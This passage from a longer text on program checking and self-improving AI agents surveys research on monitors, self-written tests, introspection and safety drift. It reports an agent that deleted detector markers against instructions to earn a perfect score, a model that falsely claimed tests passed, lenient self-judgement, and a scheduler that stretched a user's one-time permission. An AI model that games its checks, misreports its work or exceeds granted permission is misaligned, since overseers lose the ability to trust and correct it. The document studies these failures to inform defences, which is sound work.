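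Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan found a more hopeful approach in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). They gave up trying to verify that a program is right on every input, and instead checked the answer it gave on the present one. Their *program checker* takes a program P and an input x, and it may also run P on other inputs. It must satisfy two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker almost always accepts.
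- If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker almost always rejects.

One example uses the program's own answers to expose a mistake. Suppose the program, P, claims that two networks, G and H, differ in more than the names of their nodes. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles the names, and asks P whether the result is the same network as G. If G and H do differ, a correct program says yes exactly when the checker picked G. If they are the same apart from the names, the shuffled network contains no clue to which one the checker picked, so P can only guess and has a 50% chance of being caught in each round.

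Rūsiņš Freivalds had published a particularly simple test of this type in 1977. It checks whether a matrix C is the product of two other matrices, A and B, each with n rows and n columns. Each round has three steps:

1. Choose a list r of n random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Compute B × r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Compute C × r, and reject C if the two results differ.

If C is correct, the results always agree. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry in some column j. With all the other bits of r held fixed, changing the jth bit from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so they can agree for at most one of its two values. A wrong matrix therefore passes a round with probability at most 1/2, and passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1/2^20, which is less than one in a million.

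The test also takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication. For n = 1,000, the ordinary method uses a billion multiplications of numbers. Each round of the test uses at most 3 million, so 20 rounds use at most 60 million, or 6% as many.

The random bits must stay secret until the program has given its answer. Suppose the correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns 51 instead of 50. The bits (0, 1) expose the error, but the bits (1, 0) do not. An agent that could make the random-number generator return (1, 0) every time would pass all 20 rounds with the wrong matrix. The generator therefore belongs in the trusted core along with the checker.

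### Faults that the checker shares

Blum and Kannan also required the checker to take much less time than the computation it checks, not counting the time the program P spends on its own answers. This prevents the checker from repeating the computation, perhaps with the same mistake. A checker that is simpler than the program is also easier to prove correct. For example, finding times for 200 meetings that suit everybody may take a long search, but one pass through a sorted list shows whether any room has two meetings at once.

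Even a simple checker can fail if it shares a faulty part with the program it checks. Suppose the routine that multiplies numbers always returns 0. A program that uses it will return a matrix of zeros as the product of A and B. If Freivalds's test uses the same routine, the two results it compares will both be zero in every round, and the test will accept the matrix. More rounds can't help, since the one-in-a-million figure assumes that the checker's own arithmetic is correct.

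Extra monitors also help less when they share faults, and they don't help at all with a blind spot that all of them have. Suppose that each of three monitors misses a dangerous step 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it only one time in a million. But if half of each monitor's failures come from a log reader that all three use, they all miss it about one time in 200.

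The scheduler's guard has an effect if the rest of the program, R, gives different results for the two verdicts on at least one input x. Finding such an x may be hard, but checking one is simpler, so the agent can supply an x with each proposed successor. The trusted core can then run two isolated copies of the successor on x, one with each verdict, for a limited time. Only the verdict differs between the two runs, so if their outputs differ, the guard has an effect in that version, whatever the agent's reason for choosing x. A planner that ignored the guard on every input except x would also pass.

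## What experiments on self-checking AI agents show

An agent that supplies one test input to the trusted core controls only part of the evidence about its successor. Many self-improving agents control all of it, because they write both their programs and the tests those programs must pass. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such agents judge their own work.

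### High marks for failing programs

Seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari games. Each run began with a weak program and a few tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read the program, the tests and the latest results, then rewrote the program and the tests. The tests produced a *self-score* from 0 to 1, usually the share of tests the program passed.

The researchers separately measured each final program's real score over 30 episodes the model never saw. The game behaved slightly differently in these episodes. For example, it sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

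All 35 model-game pairs ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of the final programs scored below random play. GPT-5.5's programs scored a perfect 1.00 on its own tests in every game, but they scored no points in Seaquest and lost every point in Pong.

Six of the 15 played Pong and were barely worse than random, since the lowest possible score is −21 and random play averages −20.7. The other nine failed more clearly. In Space Invaders, for instance, random play averages 148 points and one program scored 0.

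Some models never found a good program, while others found one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, the program written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its self-score stayed close to 1.

This can happen without cheating. A model may base both its program and its tests on the false assumption that the ball always bounces at the same angle. The tests will then contain only such bounces, so the program will pass them all but miss most balls in the real game.

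### A gate outside the agent

Guo and colleagues first tried stricter rules for the agents' own tests. One rule let agents strengthen their tests but not weaken them, and another required each program to beat a trivial program. Each rule lowered the average Breakout score for four of the six models they compared. An agent can satisfy both rules by writing demanding tests of the wrong situations.

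They then added a hidden audit, which works as follows.

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests.
2. Software outside the agent's control runs the new program and the current one on hidden episodes, which differ from those in the final evaluation.
3. If the new program scores no worse than the current one, apart from a small allowance, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system keeps both the current program and its tests.
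4. The agent learns only whether the system accepted its proposal.

With the audit, the average Breakout score over three runs rose for all six models, in one case from 7.9 to 30.0, though the runs often differed widely. In three other games, the audit improved 9 of 12 results, left two unchanged and made one slightly worse. When the agents could also see their audit scores, the Breakout results were lower for five of the six models, perhaps because the agents began to optimise for the audit.

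These experiments did not give every setup the same number of proposed changes, so the audit might have benefited from extra search. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller Breakout comparison with four models, in which every setup got the same number of proposed changes. It included a gate that used the agent's own tests but, like the audit, kept the last accepted version after a rejection.

| Gate | Average final score | Average drop from best to final score | Average number of rejections |
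|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Agent's own tests | 13.9 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Hidden audit | 15.4 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

The audit raised the average by 7.7 points, and the self-test gate raised it by 6.2, about 80% as much, without any outside evidence. All three setups found similarly good programs at some stage, and the two gates mainly stopped the agents from overwriting them. Part of this benefit may come from changing the program less often, since a gate that rejected changes at random would also preserve some good programs.

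The remaining 1.5-point difference is too small to show that outside evidence works better. With the self-test gate, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.2 in the main experiment and 19.9 in this one, so results can vary by far more than 1.5 points. Guo and colleagues conclude that reliable self-improvement requires at least one acceptance signal outside the agent's control. Their main experiment supports this, but the fairer comparison supports it only weakly.

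The audit can also be wrong. In one run, it accepted a program whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2 although its real score had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8. The small losses that the allowance permits can add up, because the audit compares each program only with the one before it.

### What the evidence can distinguish

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on gates that use only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the probability that the gate rejects a harmless change, and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. Let P₊ be the probability distribution of the evidence when the change is harmless, and P₋ the distribution when it is harmful. Then

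α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋),

where TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

In the proof, "the gate accepts" is an event that depends on the evidence. Its probability is 1 − α for a harmless change and β for a harmful one. The difference, 1 − α − β, can't be more than TV, and rearranging gives the inequality.

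For example, suppose the only evidence about a change is whether the changed program passes all the agent's tests. If 95% of harmless changes and 90% of harmful ones pass, TV is 0.05, so the two error rates add up to at least 95%. A gate that accepts all changes that pass and rejects the rest would reject 5% of harmless changes and accept 90% of harmful ones.

The same inequality applies to outside evidence. An audit helps only if it separates harmless changes from harmful ones better than the agent's tests do. An agent that wrote varied, demanding tests could make TV large. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, the result therefore doesn't show that self-written tests are always useless.

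"Harmful" here means only that the program scores fewer points, so the study doesn't measure danger. A program could play well in every hidden episode with a guard that had no effect. Thirty final episodes would also be far too few to rule out a rare failure.

### An agent that disabled a detector

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer parallel to the scheduler's dangerous state. The system keeps an archive of coding agents that starts with just one. It repeatedly selects an agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The selected agent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system keeps the resulting agent if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The agents cannot change the underlying language model or the code that manages the archive.

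After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent also improved when run on a different language model from the one used during the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%.

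Two of the best agent's ancestors performed worse than their own parents. A gate that rejected every clear loss of performance might have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in the agents. When a conversation became very long, the language model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and its result as plain text instead of running the tool. In one case, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any.

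To detect fake tool calls, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it ran a real tool. A model that imitated the log would usually copy the markers, so markers in the model's own text indicated a fake call. Agents could score up to 2 points for avoiding fake calls and using real tools.

One agent scored 1.67 by making real progress on the fault. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without fixing the fault. It removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector still ran but could no longer find a fake call.

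Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of trick was more common when the code was visible. Hiding the code was not enough because the detector relied on markers that came from code the agent could edit. A trusted core therefore has to include the source of a detector's data as well as the detector. The researchers suggest exploring a part of the system that agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

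### Asking a network about its own state

Much of an agent's behaviour may depend on a trained network, whose internal numbers nobody can fully interpret. If the network could reliably report changes to those numbers, the agent would have another way to monitor itself.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by changing Claude models' *activations*, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. The experiment had four steps:

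1. Record the model's activations when it is asked about a word such as "bread", and subtract the average for other words. The difference represents the concept of bread.
2. Explain to the model that researchers may inject a "thought", and ask whether it detects one.
3. In some trials, add the recorded difference to the model's activations while it answers. In control trials, add nothing.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injection before mentioning the word, and names the right concept.

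Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings. It never reported an injection in 100 control trials, although its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. In one of its odd failures, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

The wording of the question strongly affects the results. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter model detected far more injections after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

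Training matters too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares versions of Gemma3-27B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It also tests a version in which researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with refusing requests, because they suspected that assistants learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect injections.

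| Study | Model | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20%, with the concept named | 0 in 100 trials |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen-32B, without the document | 0.3% | baseline |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen-32B, with the document | 39.9% | 0.6 percentage points above baseline |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B before assistant training | 39.5% to 41.7% | 42.3% |
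| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B after assistant training | 10.8% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | The same, with refusal suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | Best of seven specially trained models | 95.5% | 0% |

The tasks differ, so the rows are not a ranking. A detection rate means little by itself. The untrained Gemma model, for example, reported an injection about equally often whether or not there was one.

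Even a false-alarm rate of 7.3% would be a problem for a monitor if dangerous changes were rare. If one check in 1,000 followed a real change, only about one alarm in 115 would be real at the detection and false-alarm rates of Gemma3-27B with refusal suppressed.

Asking the same question repeatedly may not help much with missed changes either. In the Gemma study, the model detected 258 of the 500 concepts tested less than 32% of the time. Lindsey likewise found that some concepts went undetected at strengths that were enough for others to be detected.

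### What the reports depend on

A model might answer "yes" more often after an injection without detecting anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports this in Llama-3.1-8B. Injections made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked about injected thoughts, but they had almost exactly the same effect on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

This explanation does not seem to fit the larger models. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 did not answer "yes" to unrelated questions more often at the strength used in the main tests. In Gemma3-27B, a change and its exact opposite sometimes both led to a detection, so a single direction that favours "yes" can't account for all the results.

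The models might also be reacting to anything unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody edited its activations. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect an injection without identifying what it contains.

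Singh and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not establish that models introspect in the strong sense of representing facts about their own internal representations. A simple rule that reports an injection whenever some internal number gets too large could produce the same answers. This distinction may not matter much for safety, since a simple alarm is useful if it works. But if the alarm also goes off in response to strange prompts, an operator can't tell from it whether the network has changed.

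The most negative result comes from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), which took more than 78,000 measurements on eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters. The models' reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen unaltered one.

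The networks nevertheless contained the information. A simple classifier could tell from their activations whether Ferrara had intervened, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. A model specially trained to report these interventions classified all 200 test trials correctly, including 100 controls. In another model, the yes-or-no answer never changed, but the stated confidence was usually lower after an intervention, with an AUROC of 0.647.

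Ferrara tested smaller models and used different interventions, so his results do not contradict the detections in Claude or Gemma3-27B. But they suggest that a designer should have a separate program read the activations before relying on a model's own account. That program can also be part of the trusted core.

Special training makes models' reports much better, but Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that their trained models could detect injections made by new methods only if the injections changed the activations in directions similar to those used in training. Injections also influenced the trained models more easily than the originals, so detecting a change did not help the models resist it.

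All these experiments study temporary changes that researchers make while the rest of the network stays the same. A self-modification may permanently change the parameters that produce the network's report. A network that detects injected concepts well could therefore lose that ability in the same update that it needs to detect.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Another source of evidence is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another program reads this text for signs of dangerous plans. Ferrara argues that this monitoring depends on the written reasoning matching the computation that produces the answer, and he cites earlier research in which such explanations were wrong about what caused a model's behaviour.

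His own experiment is only indirect evidence on this point. A model that can't report an artificial change to its activations might still write down a plan to delete a booking, especially if it needs to work through several steps. Reading the reasoning can also reveal things that the answer leaves out. He cites a case in which a model's reasoning contained politically sensitive information that was missing from its final answer. But harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that the agent is safe, because the text may omit what determined the action.

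### Leniency towards one's own actions

An agent can also check itself by judging its actions, which requires no access to its activations. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten language models judge the same action differently when it appears to be their own.

In the baseline condition, the model saw the action in a new conversation, as material supplied by a user. In the other conditions, the action appeared as the model's own earlier output, or the model produced and rated it in a single response. The tasks included rating code for correctness and security, and rating the risk of actions such as forwarding confidential documents.

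For code correctness, the researchers could compare the ratings with actual test results. In the baseline condition, the ratings separated working code from faulty code with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the model rated its own code from an earlier turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. This means the ratings put a random pair of working and faulty pieces of code in the wrong order about 1% of the time at baseline and 11% of the time in the same-response condition.

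The models were especially lenient towards faulty code, which a monitor most needs to catch. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the project files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Ratings also shifted towards greater severity, but five to ten times less often.

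Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias appeared when the structure of the conversation implied authorship, and it was usually strongest for actions the model had actually produced. Giving the model more time to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

This can mislead developers who evaluate a monitor on examples from elsewhere. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated code written by another model, its AUROC was 0.99 even if the conversation presented the code as Sonnet's own. A developer who ran only that test would see almost no problem and might choose too lenient an approval threshold.

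Khullar and colleagues point out that developers can avoid this failure fairly easily by moving the action and its history into a new conversation before asking for a judgement. They acknowledge that their tasks were simple and that the size of the effect in long, realistic sessions is unclear. But the monitor in the new conversation is still the same model with the same knowledge, so it may make the same mistake when it judges the action as when it chose it.

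### Losing safety through experience

An agent can become less safe even if nobody attacks it and each update looks useful. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that change their own memories, tools, working rules or parameters as they gain experience. It reports evidence that experience from harmless tasks can reduce safety in agents that use the web and in agents that act in physical or simulated environments.

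They explain such losses by tracing a piece of information as the agent reuses it. Suppose the scheduler asks Priya whether it may move her meetings while she is on holiday, and she agrees. The scheduler saves a note that Priya's meetings can move. The next month, it applies the note even though she is back at work. Later, it summarises several successful cases as a rule that meetings can move without permission, and shares the rule with other offices' schedulers.

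The original information was true and harmless, but it became dangerous because the agent kept it longer, applied it to more people and gave it more authority than Priya had agreed to. Chen and colleagues warn that an update's success shows it is useful but doesn't give the agent permission to use it more widely. An agent that keeps whatever worked can accumulate many such changes, so they recommend testing safety across a series of updates instead of once.

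Repairing the agent is harder than showing that it has failed. One meeting moved without permission proves the failure, but a repair has to undo every remaining effect of the original note. If an engineer deletes the note, the general rule and its copies in other offices remain. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing these later copies, or on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive would present the same difficulty, because removing the agent that had deleted the markers would not restore them in descendants that had already inherited its code.
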